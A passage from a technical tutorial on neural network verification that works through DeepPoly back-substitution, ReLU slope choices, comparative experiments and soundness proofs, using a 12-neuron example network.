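|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x₄ | x₁ − x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
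| x₅ | 0 | 0.5x₃ + 1 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x₆ | 0 | 0.5x₄ + 1 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x₇ | x₅ + x₆ | x₅ + x₆ | [0, 3] | [0, 2] |
| x₈ | x₅ − x₆ | x₅ − x₆ | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x₉ | x₇ | x₇ | [0, 3] | [0, 2] |
| x₁₀ | 0 | 0.5x₈ + 1 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x₁₁ | x₉ + x₁₀ + 1 | x₉ + x₁₀ + 1 | [1, 5.5] | [1, 5] |
| x₁₂ | x₁₀ | x₁₀ | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |

### The property needs its own neuron

The table doesn't yet prove that x₁₁ > x₁₂, since its concrete bounds allow any difference from −1 to 5.5.

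DeepPoly therefore adds a neuron for the difference, x₁₃ = x₁₁ − x₁₂, and analyses it like any other affine neuron. The first substitution gives

x₁₃ = (x₉ + x₁₀ + 1) − x₁₀ = x₉ + 1.

x₁₀ has cancelled out, so the relaxation error of its ReLU no longer affects the bounds. Since x₉ = x₇ = x₅ + x₆ and neither x₅ nor x₆ can be negative, x₁₃ ≥ 1. The upper bound is x₁ + 3, which is at most 4. DeepPoly therefore computes the interval [1, 4] for x₁₃, and the positive lower bound proves the property.

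The proof did not use the concrete bounds of x₁₁ and x₁₂. The analysis needs concrete bounds only for neurons that feed a nonlinear step, so an implementation that checks only robustness can skip computing them for the outputs.

It is worth watching the upper bound on x₁₃ as the substitution proceeds. At each stage we can stop and put in the concrete bounds from the table:

| Expression | Largest value from the concrete bounds |
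|---|---|
| x₁₁ − x₁₂ | 5.5 |
| x₉ + 1 | 4 |
| x₇ + 1 | 4 |
| x₅ + x₆ + 1 | 5 |
| 0.5x₃ + 0.5x₄ + 3 | 5 |
| x₁ + 3 | 4 |

The bound gets looser before it tightens again. An earlier back-substitution tightened the stored bound of 3 for x₇, and replacing x₇ by x₅ + x₆ loses that improvement until the expression reaches the inputs. *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* (Zelazny, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the general trade-off. Substituting back through a ReLU layer can only loosen the expression, but it can then be concretized over neurons with more exact bounds. Every number in the right-hand column is a valid upper bound, so an implementation can keep the smallest.

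The true range of x₁₃ is [1, 3], so the upper bound is 1 too high. This excess was already present in the bound on x₇. The upper lines for x₅ and x₆ touch their ReLUs only at the ends of the interval, where x₃ or x₄ is 2 or −2. x₃ reaches an end only at a corner of the input box, where x₄ is 0 and the line for x₆ is 1 too high. Likewise, when x₄ reaches an end, x₃ is 0 and the line for x₅ is 1 too high. The two lines are never tight for the same input, and their sum is at least 1 above x₇ everywhere.

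### The same network with forward expressions

Suppose we keep DeepPoly's relaxations but write every neuron's bounds in terms of the inputs as soon as we reach it, as in the forward pass of the previous section. The bounds stay the same up to x₈, so the forward pass also gives x₇ ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3. The paper's comparison of 3 with 4 therefore supports symbolic bounds over concrete ones, but it doesn't show a difference between forward substitution and back-substitution.

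They part at the next layer. The forward expressions are

- x₉ between 0 and x₁ + 2
- x₁₀ between 0 and 0.25x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 1.5
- x₁₁ between 1 and 1.25x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 4.5
- x₁₂ between 0 and 0.25x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 1.5

For the lower bound on x₁₃, the forward pass subtracts the upper expression of x₁₂ from the lower expression of x₁₁:

1 − (0.25x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 1.5) = −0.25x₁ − 0.25x₂ − 0.5 ≥ −1.

The proof fails because the pass takes x₁₀ to be 0 when it bounds x₁₁, but takes the same neuron to be up to 2 when it bounds x₁₂.

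| Quantity | Forward | Backward | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on x₁₁ | 6 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Lower bound on x₁₃ | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Upper bound on x₁₃ | 6 | 4 | 3 |

Folding the subtraction into the final weight matrix would fix the last two rows for a forward method. The output layer then computes x₉ + 1 directly, and the forward pass also gets [1, 4]. Rewriting the output weights can't fix the first row, which comes from x₆ in an earlier layer. x₆ enters x₇ with coefficient 1 and x₈ with coefficient −1. The back-substitution for x₁₁ combines them in x₇ + 0.5x₈, where x₆ has coefficient 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The forward pass can't do this because it has already used the upper bound of x₆ for x₇ and the lower bound of x₆ for x₈.

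#### How much the cancellation is worth

Let a hidden neuron y reach some expression along two paths, with coefficient a on one and −b on the other, where a and b are positive. Let L and U be the input expressions that bound y. If a ≥ b, the two directions give these contributions to the lower bound:

- backward: (a − b)·L
- forward: a·L − b·U

The forward bound is lower by b(U − L). If b is larger than a, the gap is a(U − L), so in general it is min(a, b)·(U − L), which is never negative. When both paths carry the same sign, nothing cancels and the two directions give the same bound. So with identical relaxations, substituting backwards is never looser than carrying expressions forward.

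For x₁₃ the neuron is x₁₀, with a = b = 1, and the gap U − L is at most 2, which accounts for the drop from 1 to −1. The formula also explains an example in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020), the paper behind the verification library auto_LiRPA. With the same relaxations in both directions, the lower bound on the output of its small network is −56 forward and −42 backward. Plain interval arithmetic also gives −56. One neuron in the first hidden layer reaches the output with coefficient −3.5 through one later neuron and 2 through another. Its bounds are 0 and 7 at the worst input, so the forward pass loses 2 × 7 = 14, which accounts for the full difference between the forward and backward bounds.

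Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, explain the same effect with matrices. In a forward affine step, the gap between the upper and lower expressions becomes

U′ − L′ = |W|(U − L),

where |W| has every weight replaced by its absolute value. All the contributions are positive, so they can only add up. The backward step multiplies by W itself, and weights of opposite sign can offset each other. (The recurrence in their appendix also multiplies the forward gap by the difference between the two relaxation slopes. That can't be right, since the gap starts at zero and would stay there. The absolute values are the part of the argument that survives.)

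#### The order of substitution

Working backwards helps only if the implementation combines matching terms before replacing them with bounds. Suppose it starts with x₁₁ − x₁₂ and substitutes x₁₁ all the way back to the input before expanding x₁₂. It replaces the x₁₀ inside x₁₁ with 0, and later replaces the x₁₀ inside x₁₂ with 0.5x₈ + 1. The resulting lower bound is −1, the same failure as in the forward pass.

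*ConstraintFlow* (2024), which presents a language for specifying these analyses, states that breadth-first substitution is more precise than depth-first. Breadth-first order is easy to follow in a plain layered network, since all the variables in an expression belong to one layer. In a network with skip connections, where a neuron also feeds layers further on, one expression can contain neurons from several layers. The implementation should then replace the neurons from the latest layer first, and replace earlier ones only when no neurons from later layers remain. The 2025 specification by Singh, Sarita and colleagues does this by giving each neuron a priority equal to its layer number.

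#### When a forward method still wins

The guarantee above assumes identical relaxations, and Neurify doesn't use DeepPoly's. On x₁₃ its own rule does worse than either column of the table, with a lower bound of −1.5. But consider x₁₀ − x₂ on the same network. Neurify's upper expression for x₈ is x₂ + 1, which is never negative in the region, so it passes through the ReLU unchanged. The difference is then at most 1, which is exact. DeepPoly has to relax the ReLU over the whole interval [−2, 2] of x₈, and its bound on the difference is

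0.25x₁ − 0.75x₂ + 1.5 ≤ 2.5.

So neither tool's bounds contain the other's in every case. Which effect matters more has to come from measurement.

Shi and colleagues compared forward and backward bounds on small Transformer classifiers that label the sentiment of a sentence. They let one word's embedding vary and computed the largest perturbation for which each method could prove that the label stays the same. Fully backward bounds certified perturbations 58 to 72% larger on average than fully forward bounds on Yelp reviews, and 20 to 23% larger on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The backward bounds took 11 to 14 times as long to compute. A hybrid that ran forward through the self-attention layers, where every word interacts with every other, and backward elsewhere certified almost exactly the same perturbations as the backward method in about a sixth of the time.

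## Choosing the lower slope for an unstable ReLU

DeepPoly's lower line λx is sound for any slope λ from 0 to 1. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes a line that can rotate about the origin between the two lower edges of the triangle. Every slope is a compromise because no single linear function can follow both edges, as Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*.

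Three values are common:

- λ = 0, the flat edge y ≥ 0
- λ = 1, the diagonal edge y ≥ x
- λ = u/(u − l), a line parallel to the upper one

Neurify uses the parallel slope. So do Fast-Lin, a 2018 method for bounding ReLU networks, and DeepZ, a verifier that Singh's group built before DeepPoly. DeepZ stores each neuron as one linear expression plus a symmetric error, so its upper and lower lines must have the same slope.

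DeepPoly chooses a lower slope of 0 or 1 separately for each neuron. So does CROWN, a closely related verifier that Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) chooses the slope in the same way, but *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) uses slope 1 for every unstable ReLU in its worked example. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* analyses "always 0" and "always 1" as two separate methods, DeepPoly-0 and DeepPoly-1.

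### The area rule and the parallel slope

DeepPoly picks the slope that gives the relaxation the smaller area. To see which one that is, look at the vertical gap between the upper and lower lines. At x = l the upper line is at 0 and the lower line at λl, so the gap is −λl. At x = u the gap is u − λu = (1 − λ)u. It changes linearly in between, so the area is the width of the interval times the average of the two end gaps:

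area = ½(u − l)(u − λ(u + l)).

The slope appears only once, multiplied by u + l. If u + l is positive, a larger λ always reduces the area, and if it is negative, a larger λ always increases it. The minimum is therefore at one of the two ends:

- λ = 0 if u ≤ −l, with area u(u − l)/2
- λ = 1 if u > −l, with area −l(u − l)/2

When u = −l, every slope gives the same area, and Singh and colleagues choose slope 0. Zhang and colleagues use the same rule in CROWN, except that they choose slope 1 in this case.

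Wang and colleagues used a different criterion for Neurify. They chose the parallel slope because it minimizes the largest vertical gap, which is the larger of −λl and (1 − λ)u.

The two criteria can disagree about the same neuron. With l = −2 and u = 1:

| Lower slope | Area | Largest vertical gap | Concrete lower bound λl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/3 (parallel) | 2 | 2/3 | −2/3 |
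| 1 | 3 | 2 | −2 |

Slope 0 has the smallest area, and the parallel slope has the smallest worst gap. Slope 1 loses on both counts.

The effect of the choice depends on how lopsided the interval is. If u = −l, every slope from 0 to 1 gives the same area, and the parallel slope halves the worst gap compared with a slope of 0 or 1. If one side is much longer than the other, the parallel slope barely reduces the worst gap and nearly doubles the area. For example, with l = −10 and u = 0.1, changing from slope 0 to the parallel slope lowers the worst gap from 0.1 to 0.099 and raises the area from 0.505 to 1. The case for the area rule is therefore strongest when the interval is lopsided.

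### The best slope depends on the rest of the network

Both criteria use only l and u, but the best slope also depends on the later layers, as ReLU(x) − x and ReLU(x) + x showed in the comparison of ReluVal with Neurify. Here are the lower bounds that four slopes give for those two outputs and for ReLU(x) − x/2, again with x in [−2, 1]:

| Output | Slope 0 | Slope 1/3 | Slope 1/2 | Slope 1 | True minimum |
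|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) − x | −1 | −2/3 | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(x) − x/2 | −1/2 | −1/6 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| ReLU(x) + x | −2 | −8/3 | −3 | −4 | −2 |

The ReLU and its bounds are the same in every row, but the best slope is 1 in the first row, 1/2 in the second and 0 in the third. These slopes differ because the lower bound on ReLU(x) − cx is (λ − c)x, which can be negative somewhere in the region unless λ = c. If c is below 0 or above 1, the best slope is the closer of 0 and 1. No formula that uses only l and u can give all three slopes. The area rule gives slope 0 in every row, which is best only in the third.

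Zheng, Shi and Liu, in *Multi-path Back-propagation for Neural Network Verification*, describe DeepPoly's rule as a local optimum that need not be a global one. They analyse a small network with both the area rule and the parallel slope. The parallel slope gives wider ranges for the earlier ReLUs: [−1, 2] against [0, 2] for one in the first hidden layer, and [−1.5, 2.5] against [0, 2] for a later one. But for a neuron that subtracts one ReLU from another, the parallel slope gives [−1, 1], while the area rule gives the wider [−2, 2]. With parallel lines, the upper bound of one ReLU and the lower bound of the other have the same slope, so their input terms cancel. With slope 0, the lower bound has no input terms to cancel those in the upper bound.

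### A tie that decides the proof

The 12-neuron network from the previous section shows that the success of a proof can depend on the choice of slope. The inputs of its first two ReLUs, x₃ and x₄, both range over [−2, 2], so slopes 0 and 1 tie under the area rule. DeepPoly uses slope 0 and proves that x₁₃ = x₁₁ − x₁₂ is at least 1.

Suppose it took slope 1 instead. Then x₅ ≥ x₃ and x₆ ≥ x₄, and

x₇ = x₅ + x₆ ≥ x₃ + x₄ = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ ≥ −2.

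The upper bound on x₇ is still 3. With slope 0 the lower bound was 0, so the next ReLU, x₉ = max(0, x₇), was stable. Now x₇ has the bounds [−2, 3] and the ReLU is unstable. Since 3 > 2, the area rule chooses slope 1 again, which gives x₉ ≥ x₇. The difference is then

x₁₃ = x₉ + 1 ≥ x₇ + 1 ≥ 2x₁ + 1 ≥ −1,

and this proves nothing.

Using the parallel slope throughout gives a result in between:

| Slope for x₅ and x₆ | Bounds on x₇ | Slope for x₉ | Lower bound on x₁₃ |
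|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 3] | stable | 1 |
| 1/2 (parallel) | [−1, 3] | 3/4 (parallel) | 0.25 |
| 1 | [−2, 3] | 1 (area rule) | −1 |

CROWN's tie-break produces the bottom row. On ReLU networks, DeepPoly and CROWN choose the same slopes except at ties, and people often treat them as the same method. But ties are easy to produce, because any first-layer neuron with no bias has one when the input box is centred on zero, as it is here.

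Slope 1 does worse in this example than plain interval arithmetic, which shows that x₇, a sum of two ReLU outputs, can't be negative. The proof still works if we also use the fact that x₉ can't be negative, since it is a ReLU output. Back-substitution produces the intermediate expression x₁₃ = x₉ + 1, so x₁₃ ≥ 1. An implementation has to store x₉ ≥ 0 separately, because DeepPoly's concrete lower bound for x₉ under slope 1 is −2. It can then compute a lower bound for x₁₃ from this intermediate expression as well as from the final expression in the inputs, and keep the larger one.

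### Tighter input bounds can loosen the result

Under the area rule, tightening the bounds on a ReLU's input can worsen the lower bound on its output. For a ReLU with input in [−2, 2], DeepPoly uses slope 0, and the output's concrete lower bound is 0. If a more careful analysis shrinks the interval to [−1.5, 2], the slope changes to 1 because 2 > 1.5. The concrete lower bound then drops from 0 to −1.5, even though the area falls from 4 to 2.625.

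The effect can carry through to the verdict. Take the 12-neuron network and cut a strip off the input box, so that x₁ ranges over [−0.9, 1] and x₂ still ranges over [−1, 1]. Both x₃ and x₄ now lie in [−1.9, 2], which breaks the tie in favour of slope 1. Then x₇ lies between −1.8 and about 2.97, x₉ also gets slope 1, and the final bound is

x₁₃ ≥ 2x₁ + 1 ≥ −0.8.

So DeepPoly proves the property on the full box but not on a smaller box inside it. This happens no matter how thin a strip we remove. With x₁ in [−0.999, 1], the bound still falls from 1 to −0.998. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024), a paper on training networks that are easier to verify, warns that a minor change in a ReLU's input bounds can change DeepPoly's output bounds a great deal.

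The proof for the full box still covers the smaller one. An implementation that reruns DeepPoly on part of a region, or with tighter bounds from another tool, should keep its old intervals and intersect the new ones with them.

A slope that doesn't depend on l and u can't cause this problem. When the interval shrinks, the lower line stays where it is and the upper line comes down, so the new relaxation fits inside the old one. If the ReLU becomes stable, its exact line also lies inside the old relaxation. So always using 0, or always using 1, never loosens a bound anywhere in the network when the input region shrinks. The parallel slope does depend on l and u, but it changes gradually with them instead of jumping.

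### Experiments that compare slopes

The examples above show that each slope can give the tighter bounds. The direct measurements of which one does so more often on trained networks date from 2018 and 2023.

Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN's area rule with Fast-Lin's parallel slope on the same trained networks. For each of 100 images they picked a random wrong class and searched for the largest perturbation at which the method could still prove that the network prefers the right class. Images that the network already misclassified did not count. CIFAR-10, the second dataset, consists of small colour photographs in ten classes. These are the average L∞ radii:

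| Network | Parallel slope | Area rule | Gain | Time per image, parallel | Time per image, area rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.00823 | 0.00997 | 21% | 1.53 s | 3.57 s |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.00134 | 0.00169 | 26% | 8.98 s | 16.66 s |

For perturbations measured in the L1 and L2 norms, the gains were 19% and 21% on the MNIST network and 26% on the CIFAR-10 network. Zhang and colleagues also report that the advantage is greater on larger networks.

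The area rule took between 1.7 and 2.3 times as long across the six tests, so it sometimes exceeded the "less than 2X" given in the paper's text. This is probably partly because it uses different slopes for the upper and lower lines, so each bound needs its own pass of matrix products. When the slopes are equal, back-substitution multiplies a coefficient by the same number whatever its sign. The upper and lower bounds then share all their coefficients and differ only in the constants, so one pass is enough for both.

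*The Research and Application of Multi-path Method in Neural Network Verification*, a master's thesis by Zheng (2023), compares a wider set of slopes. In preliminary tests of one rule at a time, the area rule did best, followed by fixed slopes of 0, 1/2 and 1, in that order. The thesis gives no numbers for this ranking, so it supports the area rule as a default but doesn't show how much worse the other slopes are.

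The area rule does better on average in both comparisons, with gains of 21% and 26%. The parallel slope could still do better on some images, and Zheng's other experiments suggest that using a single rule often gives less precise results than possible.

### Running several slopes and keeping the best bound

Since every slope is sound, a verifier can run several and intersect the resulting bounds. In an example from *MpBP*, by Zheng, Liu and Shi, one slope bounds a neuron within [−1, 2] and another within [0, 2], so the neuron must lie in [0, 2].

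The method in Zheng's thesis does this at every neuron. Each rule has its own symbolic bounds and back-substitution. The verifier intersects the resulting concrete intervals, and every rule uses the intersection to build its relaxations for the next ReLU layer. This helps more than comparing the final outputs, because a good bound from one rule early in the network also tightens the other rules' later relaxations. In the 12-neuron network, running slopes 0 and 1 together keeps x₇ in [0, 3], so x₉ stays stable for both.

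Zheng ran the area rule, slope 0 and slope 1 together, and compared this with DeepPoly alone on fully connected networks. The table counts how many of 100 test images each method could verify at the middle one of nine radii:

| Network | L∞ radius | DeepPoly | Three rules together |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 16 hidden layers of 50 | 0.020 | 52 | 58 |
| MNIST, 10 hidden layers of 80 | 0.020 | 46 | 48 |
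| MNIST, 20 hidden layers of 50 | 0.020 | 31 | 37 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 hidden layers of 100 | 0.0025 | 48 | 60 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 hidden layers of 200 | 0.0025 | 57 | 61 |
| CIFAR-10, 16 hidden layers of 250 | 0.0025 | 33 | 37 |

The combination verified at least as many images as DeepPoly at every radius, and up to 12 more. These networks are deep and narrow, so an improvement in an early layer can grow over many later layers.

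The gains were larger on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small collision-avoidance networks with five inputs each. The certified radius for each of four random inputs was 25 to 30% larger on average over the networks, and 370% larger in one case. Zheng also varied the number of rules on a single network and input. DeepPoly alone certified a radius of 0.026, and adding slope 0 increased this by 57%. The radius levelled off at 0.049 with seven rules, but three or four gave most of the benefit. The running time grew in proportion to the number of rules, from 6.44 seconds for DeepPoly alone to 20.79 for three rules and 72.86 for ten.

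No choice of slopes can give tighter bounds than a linear program that keeps both lower edges of every triangle. On 20 MNIST test cases, Zheng found that this program increased the certified radius by 0.0050 on average over DeepPoly, while the three rules together increased it by 0.0023, nearly half as much. Computing each radius took 435 seconds with the three rules and about 41 hours with the linear program.

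The rules don't depend on each other within a layer, so a GPU can run them in parallel. Zheng's GPU version adds a fixed slope of 1/2 as a fourth rule. At a radius of 0.001, it verified 61 of 100 images instead of 56 on a CIFAR-10 convolutional network with about 280,000 neurons, and 27 instead of 25 on a larger network for Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs. The thesis describes the extra time as negligible.

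Zheng's thesis states that the combination is always at least as precise as each rule by itself, but this claim needs a correction. The proof treats each rule's slopes as constant, which is true of the fixed slopes but not of the area rule, whose slope can flip when another rule tightens a neuron's interval. The tables show no case where the combination was less precise than a single rule, but the proof doesn't exclude one. A user who needs the guarantee can run DeepPoly separately, without the shared intervals, and intersect its bounds with the rest.

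Every rule here also applies the same recipe across the whole network, although n unstable ReLUs allow 2^n combinations of slopes even if each slope is limited to 0 or 1. Gradient methods search these combinations directly. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) adjusts the relaxations of all neurons together to optimize the back-substituted bound on the property. Each gradient step repeats the back-substitution, which makes these methods slower. Zheng tested α-CROWN, a version of CROWN with optimized slopes, on an MNIST network with 800 hidden neurons. With 30 steps per optimization, computing one certified radius took an average of 179 seconds, compared with 2.17 seconds for the four rules. In the only case with reported radii, the radius rose from 0.019 to 0.020.

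## Proving that the bounds are sound

A positive lower bound from DeepPoly proves a property only if the bound holds for every input in the region. Singh and colleagues prove that it does, one neuron at a time. Let a be the abstract element before the analysis adds a neuron, a′ the element after, and γ(a) the set of points that a represents. They prove that each abstract transformer is sound, meaning that if we extend any point of γ(a) with the value that the real operation gives the new neuron, the extended point is in γ(a′). They also prove that each transformer preserves the invariant that γ(a) lies inside the box of concrete bounds. The real values are therefore in γ(a′), and so within the concrete bounds. The proof assumes exact real arithmetic, and rounding errors need extra care.

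### The ReLU lemma

For l < 0 < u, any x from l to u and any slope λ from 0 to 1,

λx ≤ max(0, x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The derivation of the triangle relaxation already proved the right-hand inequality. The left-hand inequality has two cases. If x < 0, then λx ≤ 0 = max(0, x), because λ ≥ 0. If x ≥ 0, then λx ≤ x = max(0, x), because λ ≤ 1.

The lower bound holds for every real x, but the upper bound needs all of the assumptions. The ReLU is above the line outside [l, u]. The line is also not a valid upper bound for stable neurons. For example, with l = 1 and u = 2, it gives 0 at x = 1, where the ReLU returns 1. An implementation that applies the unstable rule to every neuron without testing for stability is therefore unsound.

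DeepPoly counts a neuron as stable if l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0. The specification of DeepPoly that Singh, Sarita and colleagues print uses the strict inequalities l > 0 or u < 0 instead, so a neuron with l = u = 0 falls under the rule for unstable neurons, which then divides by zero. Pruning can produce such a neuron by zeroing all its weights and its bias.

### From the lemma to the transformer

The invariant guarantees that l ≤ x ≤ u at every point of γ(a), so the lemma gives both new constraints on the output y. If the neuron is stable, the same bounds imply that x never changes sign, so y = x or y = 0 is exact.

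The transformer also has to preserve the invariant for the next neuron. In the unstable case,

λl ≤ λx ≤ y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l) ≤ u,

so the box [λl, u] is wide enough.

Storing 0 as the concrete lower bound under slope 1 breaks the invariant and makes the soundness theorem false for the next ReLU step. Let x be in [−1, 2] and y = ReLU(x), with the symbolic lower bound y ≥ x and the stored interval [0, 2]. The symbolic bounds still allow x = y = −1. If the next neuron is z = ReLU(y), the analysis treats it as stable because the stored lower bound is 0, and adds the constraint z = y. This constraint excludes the point y = −1, z = 0, even though ReLU(−1) = 0.

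The final verdict isn't wrong, however, because no input makes the real network produce y = −1. The chain of theorems fails, but a different induction hypothesis repairs it: for every input in the region, the values that the network actually computes satisfy all the stored bounds, symbolic and concrete. Storing 0 is then harmless. Intersecting DeepPoly's intervals with those from another method can break the original invariant in the same way, but it is also harmless under the new hypothesis. Singh, Sarita and colleagues get this version by including the concrete bounds in their definition of γ. A soundness proof for any method that intersects bounds should use it too.

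Singh and colleagues confuse the two hypotheses in their DeepPoly proof for sigmoid and tanh. For an S-shaped function g, the lower line starts at (l, g(l)) and the upper line ends at (u, g(u)). Each line's slope is either the smaller of the two end derivatives or, where the curvature allows it, the slope of the chord. The slope of an S-curve between two points is never less than the smaller of its slopes at those points, so the lines stay on the correct sides of the curve. But to show that the invariant is preserved, they use y = g(x), which holds for values the network actually computes but not for every point of γ(a′). The same reasoning would justify storing 0 in the example above. The theorem is still true because both lines slope upwards, so on the interval the lower line never goes below g(l) and the upper line never goes above g(u).

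Max-pool needs less work. Its output is at least the input chosen as the lower bound, and at most the largest concrete upper bound.

### Back-substitution by induction

An affine neuron's symbolic bounds both equal the neuron's formula, so only its concrete bounds need a proof. Let b₁ be the symbolic lower bound of xᵢ, and let b₂, b₃, … be the successive expressions that back-substitution produces. The claim is that bₛ ≤ xᵢ for every step s and at every point of γ(a′).

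It holds for b₁ by the definition of γ. Suppose it holds for bₛ = v + Σ wⱼxⱼ, and look at one term:

- If wⱼ ≥ 0, then wⱼxⱼ ≥ wⱼLⱼ, because xⱼ ≥ Lⱼ.
- If wⱼ < 0, then wⱼxⱼ ≥ wⱼUⱼ, because multiplying xⱼ ≤ Uⱼ by a negative number reverses it.

Adding the terms gives bₛ ≥ bₛ₊₁, and therefore xᵢ ≥ bₛ₊₁. The upper bound works the same way with the inequalities reversed.

The implementation does not have to replace every variable in a step for the bounds to be sound, because a term left unchanged is equal to itself. The order of substitution therefore affects precision but not soundness.

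Back-substitution terminates because the largest variable index in the expression decreases at each step. Singh, Sarita and colleagues need a slightly more general argument, because their language lets the user choose which neurons to replace first. They represent the set of neurons still to be replaced as a binary number, with one digit per neuron in network order. Replacing a neuron changes its digit from 1 to 0 and can change only earlier neurons' digits from 0 to 1. Those digits are worth less in total than the one removed, so the number decreases with each replacement and must eventually reach zero.

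### The whole network

At the start, γ(a) and the box both equal the input region, so the invariant holds. Each transformer then adds one neuron soundly and preserves the invariant. After the last neuron, γ(a) contains the complete list of values that the network computes for each input in the region.

In particular, if the neuron for the difference between two outputs has a concrete lower bound above 0, the actual difference is above 0 for every input in the region. The proof works for any number of layers and for skip connections, because it requires only that each neuron depend on earlier ones.

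### What the "exact" theorem says

Singh and colleagues prove that the affine transformer is "sound and exact", meaning that the inclusion in the soundness statement becomes an equality. Every point that satisfies the new constraints is the result of applying the affine operation to some point in γ(a).

The theorem covers only one step, so it does not rule out spurious points already in γ(a). In the 12-neuron network from the DeepPoly paper, when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the true values are x₅ = x₆ = 1 and x₇ = 2. But the upper lines for the first two ReLUs also allow x₅ = x₆ = 1.5, and the exact rule x₇ = x₅ + x₆ then gives x₇ = 3. DeepPoly's interval for x₇ is therefore [0, 3], while the true range is [0, 2].

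The exactness theorem also doesn't constrain the concrete bounds, because DeepPoly's γ doesn't include them. A transformer that stored [−1000, 1000] for x₇ would satisfy both the theorem and the invariant.

Complete back-substitution finds the tightest interval that contains every value of xᵢ in γ(a′), which is more than either theorem requires. Once the earlier variables are fixed, the variable with the largest index in the current expression can take any value from its symbolic lower bound to its symbolic upper bound. This range is never empty because, by soundness, it contains the real value. Substituting the appropriate bound therefore gives the exact minimum over that variable, and the same holds for each variable substituted after it. So the excess in [0, 3] comes entirely from the relaxed ReLUs. Stopping back-substitution early can add more excess. For example, adding the concrete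 bounds of x₅ and x₆ gives an upper bound of 4.

### ReluVal's chain of inclusions

Wang and colleagues justify ReluVal by comparing three sets for an input box X: the true output range f(X), the symbolic interval S(X) and the interval-arithmetic result F(X). They state that

f(X) ⊆ S(X) ⊆ F(X).

The proof that f(X) ⊆ F(X) rests on *inclusion isotonicity*, which means that if an input box Y lies inside X, then the output interval F(Y) lies inside F(X). Affine steps and ReLUs both have this property in interval arithmetic, and so does any composition of them. Each single input x in X is a box of zero width, on which F returns exactly f(x). Since that box lies inside X, f(x) lies inside F(X).

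Wang and colleagues justify the two inclusions involving S(X) in only a paragraph of prose. For f(X) ⊆ S(X), they say that concretizing at a ReLU is the only source of approximation and that it over-approximates. They omit the induction showing that each neuron's value stays between its expressions L and U at every input. The affine step preserves these bounds because it swaps L and U for negative weights. The ReLU step preserves them under the paper's pseudocode, but not under the rule in its prose, which can keep an upper expression that is negative at some inputs.

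The argument for S(X) ⊆ F(X) is that interval arithmetic is a "degenerate version" of the symbolic analysis. This is true of ReluVal and takes a few lines to prove. Suppose a neuron's symbolic bounds concretize to an interval inside the one that interval arithmetic gives.

- **Affine step.** The minimum of a sum is at least the sum of the minimums, so the inclusion holds for the next neuron.
- **Stable ReLU.** Both methods apply max(0, ·) to the ends of their intervals, which keeps one inside the other.
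- **Unstable ReLU.** Both lower bounds become 0, and the largest value of ReluVal's upper bound doesn't change.

Neurify breaks the last step, since its sloping lower line goes below 0.

Wang and colleagues also say that their correctness proof carries over to symbolic intervals. Its conclusion does, but inclusion isotonicity doesn't. Here is a counterexample with inputs x and y:

h = ReLU(x), n = ReLU(y − h), output = n − y.

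Let y be in [0.2, 1] throughout. The table shows what ReluVal computes on a box and on half of it.

| | x in [−1, 1] | x in [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds on h | 0 and 1 | x and x |
| Bounds on y − h | y − 1 and y | y − x and y − x |
| Bounds on n | 0 and y | 0 and 1 |
| Interval for n − y | [−1, 0] | [−1, 0.8] |

On the smaller box, h is stable and its bounds become exact. This makes the upper expression for y − h tighter, but the expression can now be negative, so ReluVal replaces it with the constant 1, which can't cancel against y. ReluVal therefore proves that the output never exceeds 0.5 on the full box but can't prove the same bound on half of it. DeepPoly isn't inclusion isotonic either when it uses the area rule, as cutting a strip off the input box of the 12-neuron network showed. Both methods are still sound, because soundness only requires the bounds to hold on each region separately.

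### Checking the proofs automatically

Every new activation function or change to a rule needs a new proof, and the gaps above show how easily a written proof can contain errors. Singh, Sarita and colleagues built ProveSound to prove soundness automatically. A user describes a verifier in ConstraintFlow by specifying the bounds stored for each neuron, the property those bounds must satisfy and one transformer per operation, which takes 20 lines for DeepPoly.

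To cover every possible network, ProveSound relies on the fact that a transformer reads only a few neurons at a time. For a ReLU, it creates an input neuron and an output neuron, with an unknown number for each value and each bound. If the transformer reads the expression in a symbolic bound, ProveSound also adds the neurons that could appear in that expression. It makes no assumption about how these neurons connect to the rest of the network, so every real network corresponds to some choice of the unknowns.

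It then uses Z3, a solver for logical formulas over numbers, to check whether a new bound can be wrong when all the old bounds are correct. If no such case exists, the transformer is sound. Otherwise, Z3 returns a counterexample.

Back-substitution is harder to prove sound because it is a loop whose number of iterations depends on the network. The user has to supply the induction hypothesis, which for a lower bound is that the current expression never exceeds the neuron's value. ProveSound checks that this hypothesis holds at the start and that each replacement preserves it, the same two steps as in the proof by hand.

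The result holds for any number of layers but only up to a chosen layer width, whereas the proof by hand has no such limit. For DeepPoly, these are the times on a 16-core computer, with at most 2,048 inputs to an affine neuron and 10 to a pooling neuron:

| Operation | Building the query | Proving it sound | Finding a planted bug |
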